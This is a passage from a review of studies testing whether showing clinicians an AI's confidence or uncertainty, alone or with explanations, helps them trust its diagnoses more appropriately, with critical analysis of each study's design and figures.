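Researchers have also shown a model's uncertainty to dermatologists, pathologists, radiologists and other experts who interpret images. Most of the studies report average trust or overall accuracy, which can't establish whether the display corrected misplaced trust. Several include enough detail for a partial answer.

### Probabilities for seven skin diagnoses

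*Human–computer collaboration for skin cancer recognition* (Tschandl, Rinner and colleagues, 2020) is the largest and oldest study. In it, 302 people from 41 countries diagnosed images of pigmented skin lesions, choosing from seven possible diagnoses, including melanoma and ordinary moles. More than half were board-certified dermatologists, and most of the others were dermatology residents or general practitioners. Participants diagnosed each image first without support and then with one type of support.

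Readers' accuracy rose from 63.6% to 77.0% when an AI gave a probability for each of the seven diagnoses, but did not improve when the same AI gave only the probability that the lesion was malignant. That single probability might help a doctor decide whether to take a biopsy, but it doesn't distinguish melanoma from other skin cancers.

Participants seemed to respond to the size of the probabilities. When the AI favoured a different diagnosis from theirs, they switched more often if it gave its diagnosis a much higher probability than theirs. Premise 3 requires this behaviour, but it helps only if a large gap means the AI is probably right.

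The researchers then tested the effect of wrong AI predictions. In cases where the AI had given the correct diagnosis the highest probability, they rearranged the probabilities so that a random wrong diagnosis ranked highest. If the AI had been confident in the correct diagnosis, it now appeared confident in the wrong one. Among 155 participants, the original probabilities had raised accuracy by a median of 9.5 percentage points, but the altered ones lowered it by a median of 6.3, misleading experts as well as other participants.

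No group saw the AI's top-ranked diagnosis without a probability, so the experiment can't show whether the percentages made participants more or less vulnerable to these errors. Participants may have followed the top-ranked diagnosis without paying much attention to its percentage. The gap between probabilities is also likely to be largest for clear-cut lesions, where a second look might have changed participants' minds anyway.

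*A multimodal vision foundation model for clinical dermatology* (2025) reports a similar benefit from a newer model. Seeing its probabilities for seven kinds of pigmented lesion raised the accuracy of 41 clinicians from 69% to 80%. The model alone scored 81%, so the clinicians would have done about as well by accepting its top diagnosis every time.

### Describing the evidence for melanoma in words

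Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2023), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, expressed an AI's confidence in words. They recruited 116 clinicians, all but one of them dermatologists or dermatology residents. Each clinician judged whether the lesions in 15 images were melanomas or moles, and did this three times, at least two weeks apart. They worked alone in the first round and saw the AI's diagnosis in the second.

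The third round added an explanation that named the features the AI had detected, such as grey patterns, and outlined them on the image. The explanation used the phrase "strong evidence" for a feature if the AI's calibrated probability for it was above 70%, and "some evidence" otherwise. The researchers classed a prediction as high-confidence if there was strong evidence of at least one feature.

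In the second and third rounds, clinicians rated their trust in each AI decision from 1 to 10.

| Average trust | High-confidence predictions | Low-confidence predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Round 2: diagnosis only | 6.74 | 6.67 |
| Round 3: diagnosis, explanation and confidence wording | 6.95 | 6.96 |

Trust rose slightly in both columns in the third round, and the columns did not differ significantly in either round. If clinicians had used the wording to adjust their trust, the gap should have widened.

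The wording may have been hard to use because it described the strength of evidence for each feature rather than for the diagnosis. The AI diagnosed melanoma when it detected at least two melanoma features. If the evidence was strong for one and weaker for the other, the prediction counted as high-confidence even though the diagnosis depended on the weaker feature. Clinicians had to notice that the word "strong" was missing to recognise a low-confidence prediction. "Some evidence of grey patterns" also sounds more like an argument for melanoma than a warning that the AI's confidence was low.

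Whether clinicians agreed with the AI had a much larger effect on their trust. Across the two rounds, their trust ratings averaged 7.55 when they agreed with it and 4.80 when they disagreed. A clinician who has reached the same diagnosis as the AI may see little reason to examine how strong its evidence was.

Clinicians also did not rely less on the AI when it was wrong. They agreed with 63.0% of its wrong predictions in the second round and 67.9% in the third, a difference that could be due to chance. The explanations may have offset any wariness caused by the confidence wording, since the two appeared together.

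Chanda and colleagues compared clinicians' trust at the AI's two levels of confidence, but did not compare its accuracy at those levels. If its diagnoses were right about as often with "some evidence" as with "strong evidence", clinicians had no reason to trust them differently. The problem would then be the estimate (premise 1) rather than how clinicians used it.

### Low-confidence errors in pathology

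*Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology* (Bellahsen-Harrar, Lubrano and colleagues, 2025) reports a test in which eight French pathologists examined 115 biopsy slides, mostly from the larynx. They graded each slide twice, once with the AI and once without, in random order and at least two weeks apart. The possible grades were normal, low-grade dysplasia, high-grade dysplasia (a more serious precancerous change) and invasive cancer. The AI's grade appeared with a confidence percentage, the label "high" or "low", and an optional heatmap of the areas that had influenced the grade.

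The AI helped overall. The test set contained 39 slides with cancer, which made 312 readings across the eight pathologists. They missed the cancer in about 54 of these readings without the AI and in 35 with it. The AI had also missed the cancer in 19 of those 35. These 19 readings came from six slides, and the AI's confidence was low on all six.

The AI's published sensitivity implies that these six were the only cancers it missed, so its confidence score flagged every cancer it missed. Eight pathologists each read the six slides and caught the cancer in 29 of the 48 readings. The low confidence may have helped them, but no group saw the AI's grades without the confidence score, so the study can't show how much.

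The clearest signs of overreliance are five of the 19 shared misses, in which the pathologist had diagnosed the cancer correctly without the AI. In the other 14, the pathologist missed the cancer both with and without the AI. Premise 4 failed in those cases because the pathologist's own judgement was no better than the AI's. Many of the slides were hard to read because the tissue was crushed or cut at an angle.

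Pathologists also rejected correct advice from the AI. In 15 of the other missed readings, the AI had identified the cancer, with high confidence in 12, but the pathologist chose high-grade dysplasia. But they were right to overrule two high-confidence errors, in which the AI had called high-grade dysplasia a cancer.

Bellahsen-Harrar and colleagues conclude that less experienced pathologists did not take the confidence score into account. They recommend making low confidence more prominent, for example with a pop-up alert, and training pathologists in the limits of AI, but they tested neither idea. An alert might have prevented some of the five misses that look like overreliance. It would have helped with the other 14 only if it had led the pathologist to better evidence than their own reading, such as a colleague's opinion or another section of the tissue.

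### Uncertain and confident errors with blood cells

Wang and colleagues designed a small user study that could have separated errors that an uncertainty score flags from errors that it doesn't. Five medical experts each saw nine images of blood cells with a model's classification and uncertainty score, and rated how much they agreed. The predictions were of three types:

- three were correct, with low uncertainty
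- three were wrong, with high uncertainty
- three were wrong, with low uncertainty

The experts agreed with wrong predictions in 12 of 30 responses. Wang and colleagues conclude that uncertainty scores alone are not enough to prevent overreliance, but they don't report how many of the 12 involved high uncertainty. Half of the 30 responses concerned confident errors, which the score didn't flag. If all 12 agreements were with confident errors, the experts rejected every error the score flagged, and the problem was that the score missed the others. If the 12 were split evenly between confident and uncertain errors, the score made no difference. The study also had no group without scores, so it's unknown how often experts would have accepted these errors anyway.

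After giving their first answer, the experts saw an explanation of the uncertainty, which highlighted the parts of the image that contributed most to the score, such as an unusually shaped nucleus. They then said whether the explanation had changed their confidence in the prediction. It tended to increase their confidence in correct predictions and reduce it in wrong predictions with high uncertainty.

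The results were mixed for confident errors. In four of 15 responses, the explanation made the expert more confident in a wrong prediction. Each time, the expert said this was because the explanation matched their own sources of uncertainty. They seem to have taken the shared doubt as a sign that the model was reliable, when it should have made them less sure of the answer.

### Higher trust in outlines of spinal lesions

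*Deep learning segmentation with uncertainty quantification for spinal tuberculosis* (Duan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that trust rose with an uncertainty display, but the task was not diagnosis. The AI outlined the diseased area on MRI scans of patients already diagnosed with spinal tuberculosis, which helps surgeons plan an operation. A coloured map showed where the outline was uncertain.

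Nine physicians each assessed 30 outlines, 15 with the map and 15 without. They gave the AI an average trust rating of 3.8 out of 5 with the map and 3.2 without it. They took 39 seconds per case with the map and 45 without it.

The rise in average trust doesn't show that the physicians' trust was better placed. Duan and colleagues had chosen ten good outlines, ten of medium quality and ten poor ones, so the average could have risen because physicians trusted the better outlines more or because they trusted all the outlines more, including the poor ones. The researchers compared trust ratings by the physicians' seniority but not by the quality of the outlines.

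Physicians also rated the outlines higher when they saw the map (3.7 against 3.4 out of 5), although the map doesn't change the outlines. The map may have made the outlines look more accurate than they were, or the outlines shown with maps may have been better to begin with. The researchers describe balancing the two sets for lesion size, lesion location and hospital, but not for outline quality. The shorter review time may mean that physicians found the doubtful areas more quickly, or that they checked less carefully.

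The AI misclassified 2.1% of pixels in the third of cases with the lowest uncertainty and 18.4% in the third with the highest. In four of the five cases where the outline was obviously wrong, the uncertainty map marked the faulty area. These results support premise 1, but they don't show whether physicians noticed the marked areas or trusted the AI's outline less there.

### What radiologists say would change their minds

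Researchers can also ask clinicians whether they use an AI's confidence. In *Algorithmic transparency and interpretability measures improve radiologists' performance in BI-RADS 4 classification*, Jungmann, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2022) had four radiologists classify 200 breast lesions as benign or malignant. All the lesions had looked suspicious enough for a biopsy, and about half were malignant. The radiologists first judged cropped mammograms alone, then with a heatmap of the areas that most influenced the AI's output, and finally with the AI's diagnosis and a certainty between 0% and 100%.

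Afterwards, all four said the AI's certainty affected their trust in its prediction. They said a certainty of 70–80%, together with a plausible heatmap, had led them to revise their diagnosis.

This threshold was sensible only if the AI was right often enough at that level of certainty, and the researchers acknowledge that they had not calibrated the percentages. The AI's overall accuracy was about 73%, compared with 75% for the radiologists, so the radiologists had no general reason to defer to it. If the AI was overconfident, as uncalibrated networks often are, its predictions with 75% certainty might have been less reliable than the radiologists' diagnoses.

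The radiologists each changed their diagnosis about 21 times on average, and 64% of the changes were correct. Their accuracy rose to 77.8%. But Jungmann and colleagues don't report how certain the AI was when the radiologists changed their minds, so the study doesn't show whether the radiologists behaved as they said. Reverberi and colleagues could compare decisions at each level of perceived confidence in their endoscopy experiment. Statements about trust can also differ from behaviour, as they did among the radiologists in Gaube and colleagues' study.

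A radiologist may not know why they changed a diagnosis. These four had read all the images twice without the AI, six weeks apart, and their two readings agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.31 to 0.60, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Since they called about half the lesions malignant, this implies they gave a different answer the second time for roughly 20% to 35% of the lesions. That is far more changes than the 21 or so they made after seeing the AI's output.

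This inconsistency is also a problem for studies that compare sessions held weeks apart. Ordinary variation between readings, rather than overreliance, may explain why pathologists missed some of the five cancers with the AI that they caught without it.

### A randomised trial with pharmacists

The best comparison of the same AI advice with and without uncertainty comes from a trial in which pharmacists checked that bottles contained the right medicine. This task isn't diagnosis, but it also requires an expert to judge an image. In *Effect of Uncertainty-Aware AI Models on Pharmacists' Reaction Time and Decision-Making*, Lester, Rowell and colleagues (2025) had 30 American pharmacists compare photographs of filled bottles with reference images and accept or reject each bottle.

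Every pharmacist checked 100 bottles with advice from an AI, which recommended accepting or rejecting each one. The researchers randomly chose half of the pharmacists to also see an uncertainty plot. To make each plot, they ran the image through the network 50 times with Monte Carlo dropout and plotted the 50 probabilities for the pill the AI had identified. A narrow cluster at a high probability indicated high confidence. The researchers included more errors than the AI would normally make, so that its advice was right for 82 bottles and wrong for 18.

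| AI's advice | Bottles | Correct decisions without the plot | Correct decisions with the plot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept (right) | 60 | 99.2% | 94.1% |
| Reject (right) | 22 | 91.8% | 96.1% |
| Accept (wrong) | 2 | 76.7% | 83.3% |
| Reject (wrong) | 16 | 81.2% | 86.2% |
| All advice | 100 | 94.2% | 93.1% |

These figures imply that pharmacists followed 14% of the wrong advice with the plot, compared with 19% without it. They also followed less of the right advice, 95% compared with 97%. The plot therefore reduced the rate of overreliance more than it increased the rate of underreliance. But right advice was much more common, so overall accuracy was about one percentage point lower with the plot.

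Lester and colleagues argue that the trade-off is worthwhile because rejecting a correct bottle leads only to a second check, while accepting a wrong one can harm a patient. They describe the plot as a safeguard against bad advice to accept the wrong medicine. The evidence for this benefit is thin, because there were only two such bottles and 15 pharmacists in each group, so 83.3% and 76.7% represent 25 and 23 correct decisions out of 30. There is stronger evidence of a safety benefit from the 22 wrongly filled bottles that the AI correctly advised rejecting. Pharmacists with the plot rejected them about 317 times out of 330, compared with 303 without it.

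The extra rejections of correctly filled bottles are harder to explain as a response to uncertainty. Kim, Marshall and colleagues' *The Effects of Presenting AI Uncertainty Information on Pharmacists' Trust* (2025), which analyses trust ratings from the same trial, reports that the plot showed high confidence every time the AI correctly advised accepting a bottle. Pharmacists who saw the plot still rejected more of these bottles. The plot may have made them more cautious in general by reminding them that the AI could be wrong. If so, it partly failed the second half of premise 3, which requires clinicians not to discard good advice elsewhere.

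By the end of the session, pharmacists with the plot rated their trust in the AI higher than those without it, even though they had followed slightly less of its advice. Their trust also rose more after the AI correctly advised accepting a bottle and fell more after it advised accepting a wrong one. Kim and colleagues suggest that the fall was larger because the plot had shown high certainty when the AI was wrong.

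After the AI correctly advised rejecting a bottle, trust fell among pharmacists who saw the plot but rose among those who didn't. The plot showed a wide spread of probabilities for 16 of these 22 bottles, so seeing the uncertainty seems to have reduced trust in correct advice. But pharmacists rated their trust only after learning whether their decision had been correct, so their ratings don't show whether the plot had helped them anticipate an error.

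### Which studies could have detected a correction

A study can show that uncertainty estimates correct misplaced trust only if it compares people who see the same advice with and without the estimates, and reports results separately for right and wrong advice. Few of these studies did both.

| Study | Participants | Main outcome | Same advice without uncertainty? | Right and wrong advice separated? |
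|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tschandl and colleagues | 302 | Accuracy | No | Yes, by altering the advice |
| Chanda and colleagues | 116 | Trust, accuracy | Yes, but the other version also added explanations | For agreement, not for trust |
| Lester and colleagues | 30 | Accuracy | Yes | Yes |
| Duan and colleagues | 9 | Trust, time | Yes | No |
| Bellahsen-Harrar and colleagues | 8 | Accuracy | No | Yes, for missed cancers |
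| Wang and colleagues | 5 | Agreement | No | Yes, but not by uncertainty for wrong advice |
| Jungmann and colleagues | 4 | Accuracy, interviews | No | Only for changed diagnoses |

Only the pharmacist trial could have shown whether the uncertainty display corrected misplaced trust. But it had 15 people in each group, so a few unusually cautious pharmacists could have had a large effect on the results.

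The melanoma study measured agreement with wrong predictions before and after the confidence wording appeared, but the explanations appeared at the same time, so it could not isolate the effect of the wording. The study could also have missed a modest benefit. Judging by its confidence interval, it had an 80% chance of detecting a drop of about nine percentage points in agreement with wrong predictions, and a lower chance of detecting a smaller drop.

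The choice of comparison matters more than the number of participants. Tschandl and colleagues had ten times as many participants as the pharmacist trial, but no group that saw the AI's diagnosis without probabilities. The pathology study also lacked this kind of comparison, and could have added a third reading in which pathologists saw the AI's grades without its confidence. Duan and colleagues could look for a correction in trust without new readings, by comparing the ratings they already have for good and poor outlines.

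## Probabilities shown together with explanations

The melanoma study left open whether explanations weaken the effect of stated confidence. The question matters more now that clinicians can consult language models, which usually give reasons for a diagnosis and can sound just as convincing when they are wrong. A doctor who sees "70% pneumonia" might keep considering other causes, but stop after reading a paragraph on why the X-ray suggests pneumonia. Researchers have to vary the probability and the explanation separately to find out whether stated uncertainty still limits trust when the AI gives reasons.

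### Medical students choosing a medicine

*When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm* (Khanna, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studied probabilities shown together with explanations, using 257 medical students at a large teaching hospital in China. Each student worked through 15 written cases, for a total of 3,855 decisions. The paper calls these decisions diagnoses, but the students chose which of five medicines to prescribe. GPT-4o supplied the advice and was right in 73.4% of cases. The students were right 61.7% of the time on ten similar questions without help.

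The researchers randomly assigned the students to four groups. Two groups saw a single recommendation, and two saw the AI's leading options with a probability for each. In each pair, one group also saw an explanation. In one case, a 68-year-old man who had once had a heart attack needed a drug to lower his blood fats. The display with probabilities gave 70% to atorvastatin, a statin, and 30% to fenofibrate, which works mainly on triglycerides, a different type of fat. The explanation covered his test results and the reasons for putting a statin first.

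Before seeing the advice, students divided 100 points among the five medicines according to how likely each was to be right. They did so again afterwards, and earned more money for estimates closer to the truth. Khanna and colleagues define accuracy as the share of points given to the right medicine.

| What students saw | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong | All cases |
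|---|---|---|---|
| Single recommendation | 89.0% | 10.4% | 68.1% |
| Probabilities | 85.7% | 18.2% | 67.7% |
| Single recommendation with explanation | 95.6% | 7.3% | 72.1% |
| Probabilities with explanation | 91.7% | 11.6% | 70.4% |

With the two formats combined, explanations raised accuracy by 6.3 percentage points when the AI was right and lowered it by 4.9 points when the AI was wrong. Because the AI was usually right, explanations raised accuracy by 3.3 points overall. They mainly harmed students whose first choice was right when the AI's was wrong. These students ended with 35.7% of their points on the right medicine if they saw no explanation, and 21.3% if they saw one.

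Without explanations, the probabilities made almost no difference to overall accuracy (67.7% against 68.1%). Explanations of wrong advice lowered accuracy by 6.6 points when students saw probabilities and by 3.1 points when they saw a single recommendation. This is the opposite of the hypothesis the researchers tested, that probabilities would limit the harm from such explanations. Khanna and colleagues suggest that an unexplained probability leaves students in doubt, and that an explanation turns this doubt into false certainty.

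### Inferring trust from a change of belief

To measure how much the students trusted the AI, the researchers compared their changes of belief with Bayes' rule. Their model assumes that the AI is right with probability μ and that, when it errs, it is equally likely to recommend any of the four wrong medicines. A student who updates correctly then follows this formula:

revised odds = student's odds × 4μ / (1 − μ)

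With μ at 0.73, the advice raises the odds that the recommended medicine is correct by a factor of about 10.8. A student who had put 30 points on that medicine should therefore raise that to 82 points.

An explanation adds another factor:

revised odds = student's odds × 4μ / (1 − μ) × exp(λq)

Here q is how good the explanation seems, from 0 to 1, and λ is how easily explanations persuade the student. If the extra factor were 1.5, the student in the example would end at 87 points instead of 82. The model assumes that explanations seem equally good, on average, for right and wrong advice, so the extra factor pushes students toward the right medicine when the AI is right and away from it when the AI is wrong.

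The first formula also works backwards. From a student's points before and after the advice, the researchers could calculate the accuracy that the student implicitly assigned to the AI. Suppose a student moves from 30 points to 85. The odds have risen by a factor of 13.2, and the value of μ that produces this factor is about 0.77, so the student has treated the AI as 77% accurate. (The paper's own version of this example gives about 85%, which doesn't follow from its formula.)

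Students who saw explanations treated the AI as 88.2% accurate when it was right and 79.2% accurate when it was wrong. Without explanations, the figures were 83.9% and 75.8%. All four figures are above the AI's actual accuracy of 73%, and Khanna and colleagues count the excess as overreliance.

That standard is harsh. Students were told only that the AI was more than 70% accurate, so a student who assumed 80% had not misread anything. The calculation also treats the recommendation as the only new evidence, but an explanation might remind a student that a test result is dangerously high. A student who checks that and finds it relevant has good reason to become surer than the AI's average accuracy would justify. Students also gave right advice more weight than wrong advice, with or without explanations, so they were using some knowledge of their own.

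### Whether explanations cancelled the stated doubt

The best evidence for the researchers' interpretation comes from cases where the AI was wrong. Students who saw probabilities without explanations treated the AI as 71.7% accurate, which is close to the truth. Students who also saw explanations treated it as 79.7% accurate, about the same as those who saw a single recommendation with an explanation (78.6%). By this measure, explanations removed all the caution that the probabilities had produced. However, the paper is inconsistent about how many wrong pieces of advice there were in the groups with probabilities, giving 516 in one analysis and 649 in the analysis of implied accuracy.

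Explanations also made students more certain. The researchers measured certainty by squaring the share of points on each medicine and adding the results, so that 1 means all the points are on one medicine and 0.2 means an even split. When the AI was wrong, average certainty rose from 0.840 without an explanation to 0.886 with one.

The effect appears weaker in the accuracy figures. When the AI was wrong and neither group had explanations, students who saw probabilities were 7.8 percentage points more accurate than those who saw a single recommendation. When both groups had explanations, the difference was 4.3 points, so the probabilities lost almost half of their protective effect. Students who saw both probabilities and an explanation were still slightly more accurate on the AI's errors than students who saw a single recommendation with no explanation (11.6% against 10.4%).

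Explanations may have done more harm in the groups with probabilities only because those students had more accuracy to lose. Their accuracy fell from 18.2% to 11.6%, a relative loss of 36%, while accuracy in the other groups fell from 10.4% to 7.3%, a relative loss of 30%. The two drops differ by 3.5 percentage points, but the published standard errors (2.4 and 2.1) imply a standard error of about 3.2 for that difference, so it could easily be due to chance. *AI Transparency Paradox*, an earlier draft by Khanna, Wang and colleagues, presented the same accuracy figures mainly as evidence that explanations had similar effects in both formats.

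Besides raising doubt, the probabilities gave students the name of a second medicine. Suppose that fenofibrate was the right drug for the man with the heart attack. A student who copied the displayed probabilities would put 30 points on the right answer, while a student who copied the single recommendation would put none on it. The first student would be more accurate without being more sceptical of the AI. If an explanation then argued for the statin over fenofibrate, it would lead students to move points away from the right answer, and they would appear to have lost a healthy doubt.

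For the same reason, the two formats were not equivalent, contrary to the model's assumption. If the AI had reported its average accuracy, it would have given about 73% to its first choice and about 7% to each of the other four medicines. The display in the example gave three medicines no probability.

### How much the probabilities revealed

There is another possible reason why the probabilities failed to improve decisions. They may have contained little information about which recommendations were wrong.

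The paper's one clue is in its analysis of when an AI should give explanations. The AI's confidence was above 85% in 52% of cases, and it was right in 74.4% of those. Since it was right in 73.4% of all cases, it must have been right in about 72.3% of the rest. (The paper also calls this cut-off the 85th percentile, but at most 15% of cases could exceed that.)

| AI's confidence | Cases per 100 | Right | Wrong |
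|---|---|---|---|
| Above 85% | 52 | 39 | 13 |
| 85% or lower | 48 | 35 | 13 |

Half of the errors had high confidence. A display that showed only whether confidence was above or below the cut-off would have an AUROC of about 0.51, barely better than chance. The high-confidence recommendations were also much less accurate than the AI's confidence implied. If students saw percentages based on this confidence, premise 1 did not hold, and the experiment provides little evidence about how they would have used a better estimate.

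This would explain why the probabilities lowered trust without making it more selective. They reduced accuracy by 3 to 4 points when the AI was right and increased it when the AI was wrong. Students expecting probabilities also expected less of the advice, even before seeing the percentages for a particular case. The researchers asked students to predict how much the advice would sharpen their estimates, and converted the answers to a scale from 0 (learning nothing) to 1 (becoming certain). In cases where the AI then gave correct advice without an explanation, students expecting a single recommendation averaged 0.86 and those expecting probabilities averaged 0.71. The gap was similar in cases where the AI then gave wrong advice.

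One result does fit the idea that explanations cancel the effect of stated uncertainty. In the high-confidence cases, explanations of wrong advice lowered accuracy by only 2.5 points, compared with 4.9 across all cases. Since half of the errors had high confidence, the drop in the other half must have been about 7 points. Explanations therefore seem to have lowered accuracy more when the AI's confidence was lower. But these figures combine students who saw probabilities with students who did not, so the displayed percentages can't be the whole reason. Students may also find it easier to reject wrong answers in the lower-confidence cases, which again leaves more accuracy for an explanation to remove.

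Khanna and colleagues propose showing explanations only when the AI's confidence is high. They estimate that this would raise accuracy by 4.4 points, compared with 3.3 for explaining every recommendation. But 4.4 appears to be the average gain in the 52% of cases that would receive an explanation. Accuracy in the other 48% would not improve, so the average gain over all cases would be about 2.3 points, less than the 3.3 from explaining every recommendation.

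### Confidence chosen at random

In an experiment run in 2022, 220 American physicians saw a confidence percentage and an explanation with every diagnosis that a simulated AI suggested. The chest X-rays and the mix of right and wrong advice were the same as in Gaube and colleagues' experiment. Some physicians saw local explanations, in which a box marked the part of the X-ray that had supposedly led to the diagnosis. Others saw global explanations, in which a typical X-ray of the suggested condition appeared beside the patient's.

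The researchers chose each confidence percentage at random between 65% and 94%, so right and wrong advice both came with about 80% confidence on average. The physicians would have done best to ignore the percentage, but they had no way of knowing this.

The physicians' confidence in their own diagnoses hardly changed with the AI's stated confidence, which also made no significant difference to how useful they found the advice. The type of explanation had a larger effect on their behaviour. When the AI's advice was right, physicians were accurate in 92.8% of readings with a box and 85.3% with a comparison image. When the advice was wrong, the figures were 23.6% and 26.1%, and the difference was not significant. The researchers also measured trust by how quickly physicians aligned their diagnosis with the AI's. By this measure, physicians trusted the AI more with boxes than with comparison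 images, whether it was right or wrong.

Stated confidence affected accuracy in combination with the type of explanation and the physician's specialty. When the advice was right, internal and emergency physicians did better with boxes than with comparison images only if the AI's confidence was high (80% to 94%), while radiologists did so only if it was low (65% to 79%). The researchers suggest that boxes shown with high confidence are especially persuasive to non-specialists, and that radiologists are especially sceptical of comparison images shown with low confidence. However, the researchers had drawn tighter boxes and chosen more typical comparison images for high-confidence advice, so the physicians may have responded to these differences rather than to the percentages.

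No group saw percentages without explanations, so this experiment can't show whether the explanations weakened the effect of the percentages. The percentages also covered a narrow range. Even the least confident suggestion was given about a two in three chance of being right, which is only a weak warning that it might be wrong.

A smaller experiment found that confidence did affect trust. Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan (2025), in *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, asked 28 American clinicians, mostly radiologists, to diagnose breast ultrasound images with an AI that was 81% accurate. The clinicians first worked alone, then saw the AI's diagnosis, then its probabilities for healthy tissue, a benign tumour and a malignant one. In the last two stages they also saw the suspected tumour's location. High confidence increased their trust but led to overreliance,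 which reduced their accuracy. Low confidence reduced their trust and their agreement with the AI, and they took longer to decide.

The two experiments may not conflict. Rezaeian and colleagues used a real model, whose confidence probably depended on how clear the image was. Clinicians would tend to agree less with its low-confidence diagnoses even if they ignored the percentages, because they could see that the image was hard to read. The other experiment used random percentages, which were unrelated to image clarity, and the physicians' ratings barely changed with them. The ultrasound study also showed the stages in a fixed order, so practice or fatigue could account for differences between stages.

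Experiments outside medicine also give mixed results. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people were more confident in their decisions when the AI was more certain, but neither of two types of explanation changed their confidence. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) reports that when people answered questions with an AI, the AI's confidence did not strongly predict whether they switched to its answer. The effect of that confidence depended substantially on the quality of the explanation.

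### Explanations as evidence of error

If explanations of wrong advice were usually less convincing than explanations of right advice, they could help clinicians catch errors that the AI's confidence doesn't reveal. Khanna and colleagues assume in their model that this can't happen. Several experiments from 2026 suggest that whether it happens depends on what the explanation contains.

*Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration* (Teng, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of 111 inexperienced medical students whose results fit the assumption. According to EndoAI (2026), students who saw misleading AI explanations were right 9% of the time, compared with 21% for those who saw none. Students who saw correct explanations were right 23% of the time, which was not a significant improvement over seeing none. Both kinds of explanation increased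 confidence by about the same amount, from 1.4 to 1.9 on a three-point scale. These students evidently could not tell a good explanation from a bad one, but the questions were also very hard for them.

In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026), 101 American radiologists diagnosed 20 cases, either alone or with one of three kinds of advice from GPT-4. Those who saw a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those who worked alone, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation. When the diagnosis and any explanation were both wrong, radiologists who saw the reasoning gave the AI's diagnosis in 30.4% of cases, about as often as those who saw the plain diagnosis (30.6%).

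A third group saw five possible diagnoses, ranked from most to least likely, with a short justification for each. This is the closest the experiment came to combining stated uncertainty with reasons. The radiologists in this group followed the AI's first choice in 63% to 80% of the cases where it was wrong, and were not significantly more accurate than those who worked alone. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five seems complete, so doctors stop thinking of other diagnoses.

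The formats are hard to compare directly because GPT-4 generated new advice for each one. It was right in 16 of the 20 cases with step-by-step reasoning, 15 with the plain diagnosis, and 13 with the list (counting only its first choice). Each group of radiologists therefore saw different errors, with only four in the step-by-step group, and some errors may have been easier to spot than others. Step-by-step reasoning still did best when the researchers adjusted for whether the AI's advice was correct.

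Cited sources can also help doctors judge an answer. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) tested CORA, a system that answers dermatology questions and cites guidelines, textbooks and case reports. Forty-six physicians answered 16 questions each, saw CORA's answer, judged whether each source supported it, and could then change their own answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

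The physicians' judgements of the sources helped predict whether CORA's answer was right. When most of the physicians who rated a question thought at least one source supported the answer, CORA was right 92.9% of the time, compared with 65.8% when they found no support. Their judgements had an AUROC of about 0.70, well above the 0.51 for GPT-4o's confidence in the experiment with medical students.

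But some wrong answers also came with sources that seemed to support them, and these answers were as dangerous as confident errors. In 48 decisions, a physician started with the right answer and CORA gave a wrong one. Physicians gave up their own answer in 15 of the 23 cases where they thought a source supported CORA's, but in only 2 of the 25 where they found no support. The sources may not have caused all of these changes, because a physician who already found CORA's answer persuasive may have been more inclined to see support for it.

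Explanations can affect trust without affecting accuracy. Chu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal presentation of decision explanations*, showed 22 clinicians an AI's reasoning about lung disease as a decision tree, a flowchart, a table or highlighted text. The clinicians gave highlighted text the highest trust ratings, but the format made no significant difference to their accuracy. They were right more than 95% of the time even when the AI was less reliable, so there was little room for improvement. HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* describes another 2026 study, on skin diagnosis, in which clinicians did best with the AI's prediction and no explanation.

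Spitzer, Chanda, Chu and their colleagues changed or assessed the explanations but did not vary the AI's stated confidence. To test whether explanations lead clinicians to disregard the AI's stated doubt, researchers could repeat the four-group experiment with an AI whose confidence distinguishes well between its right and wrong answers. Every group would also need to see the same alternatives, so that the formats differed only in the percentages. If explanations have this effect, clinicians who read them with the percentages should follow advice given with 60% confidence almost as readily as advice given with 95%, while clinicians who see only the percentages should not.

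## Percentages, words, prediction sets, past performance, or no advice at all

Developers can present the same uncertainty estimate in several ways, and clinicians may misread some of them more easily than others. Suppose an AI examines a photograph of a pigmented spot and gives a 72% probability to a harmless mole, 22% to melanoma and 6% to a wart. A dermatologist might see any of these displays:

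| Form | What appears on the screen |
|---|---|
| Percentage | Mole, 72% confidence |
| Frequency | Mole. Out of 100 predictions like this one, 72 are right |
| Words | "I'm not sure, but this looks like a mole" |
| Prediction set | Mole or melanoma. Lists like this contain the true diagnosis 95% of the time |
| Past performance | Mole. The AI was right about 70% of similar spots and 85% of all spots |
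| Abstention | No diagnosis. Refer to a specialist |

Most experiments on these forms used laypeople. These experiments can show which displays people misread, but the effects on accuracy may differ for clinicians, who know more.

### Percentages and frequencies

A percentage gives the estimate exactly, but people may disagree about whether a given figure is high or low. *Too Sure for Our Own Good* (Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues, 2026) notes that some studies have treated 75% as high confidence and others as medium. People may also be unsure what the number measures, as with the polyp score that ran from benign to premalignant.

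Frequencies may be easier to understand than percentages. Cao, Liu and Huang (2024), in *Designing for Appropriate Reliance*, had 50 laypeople judge whether 15 skin images showed melanoma or a mole. Participants gave an answer, saw the AI's answer and could then change their own. Depending on the group, the AI's answer came with no confidence estimate, its raw confidence as a percentage, a calibrated percentage or a calibrated frequency. When participants disagreed with the AI, only those who saw frequencies were more likely to switch to its answer if its confidence was higher. Each group had only about a dozen people.

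The frequency display also differed from the percentages in scale. At 72% confidence, participants read that the AI would call 72 out of 100 similar images benign and that 51 of those 72 would actually be benign. The researchers got 51 by multiplying 72 by 72%. At 90% confidence the two numbers would be 90 and 81, and at 60% they would be 60 and 36. The second number therefore falls much faster than the confidence, and participants may have responded to this steeper scale rather than to the use of frequencies. The statement is also confusing, because an AI that treats similar images alike would call all 100 of them benign, and 72 would be benign if its confidence is calibrated.

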